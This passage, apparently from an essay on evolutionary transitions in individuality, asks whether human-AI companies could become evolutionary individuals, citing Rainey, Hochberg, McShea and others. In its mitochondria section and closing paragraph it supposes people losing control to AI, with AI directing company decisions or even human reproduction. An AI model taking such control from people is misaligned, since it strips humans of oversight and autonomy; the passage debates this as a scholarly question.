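Neither McShea nor Nejad Kourki was writing about human-AI composites. McShea calls his judgments impressionistic, takes no strong stand on whether human societies have become individuals, and leaves aside transitions that may still be underway. Rainey agrees with him that human societies are unlikely to become like beehives. Schönfeldt's proposal could address the second reason, since cheap copying might lead companies to found successors instead of growing. It does much less to address the others, because employees would still have lives outside the company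 and could still leave.

Whether a company's reproduction was internal would depend on who carried it out. If its own managers and AI agents decided to found a new company, copied the system and hired the staff, most of the process would be internal. If investors chose which companies to copy and an outside supplier did the copying, they would be the scaffold.

### People in the role of mitochondria

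Rainey warns that people might not remain in charge of a human-AI composite. They could end up like mitochondria, which are essential to the cell but subordinate to a nucleus that came from the other partner. Having created AI would not protect them, because selection on the composite would favor whatever arrangement left the most offspring.

Hochberg is less worried. In the statement from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, he says that such a change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since many earlier transitions involved a loss of autonomy and led to more complex and stable forms of life. However, complexity and stability are properties of the new individual, and its parts may not have benefited. Rainey writes in his essay that such a future would probably horrify people today, while those living in it might hardly know that their ancestors had been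 independent.

The comparison with mitochondria doesn't fit the device rule well. Under the rule, a device gets a successor only when its owner has a child, so at the start the AI is closer to the mitochondrion, which lost control of its own reproduction. For the roles to reverse, AI would have to control whether and when people had children, and people would have to lose the ability to reproduce without it.

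People could also lose control to AI without any transition in individuality. A company might follow an AI system's instructions in every decision and never start another company. Its employees would have little autonomy, but selection would have no population of such companies to act on. Nejad Kourki makes a related point about societies, citing David Graeber and David Wengrow's evidence that some early cities were complex without strong central control. How much a group controls its members is therefore an unreliable sign of whether it has become an evolutionary individual.
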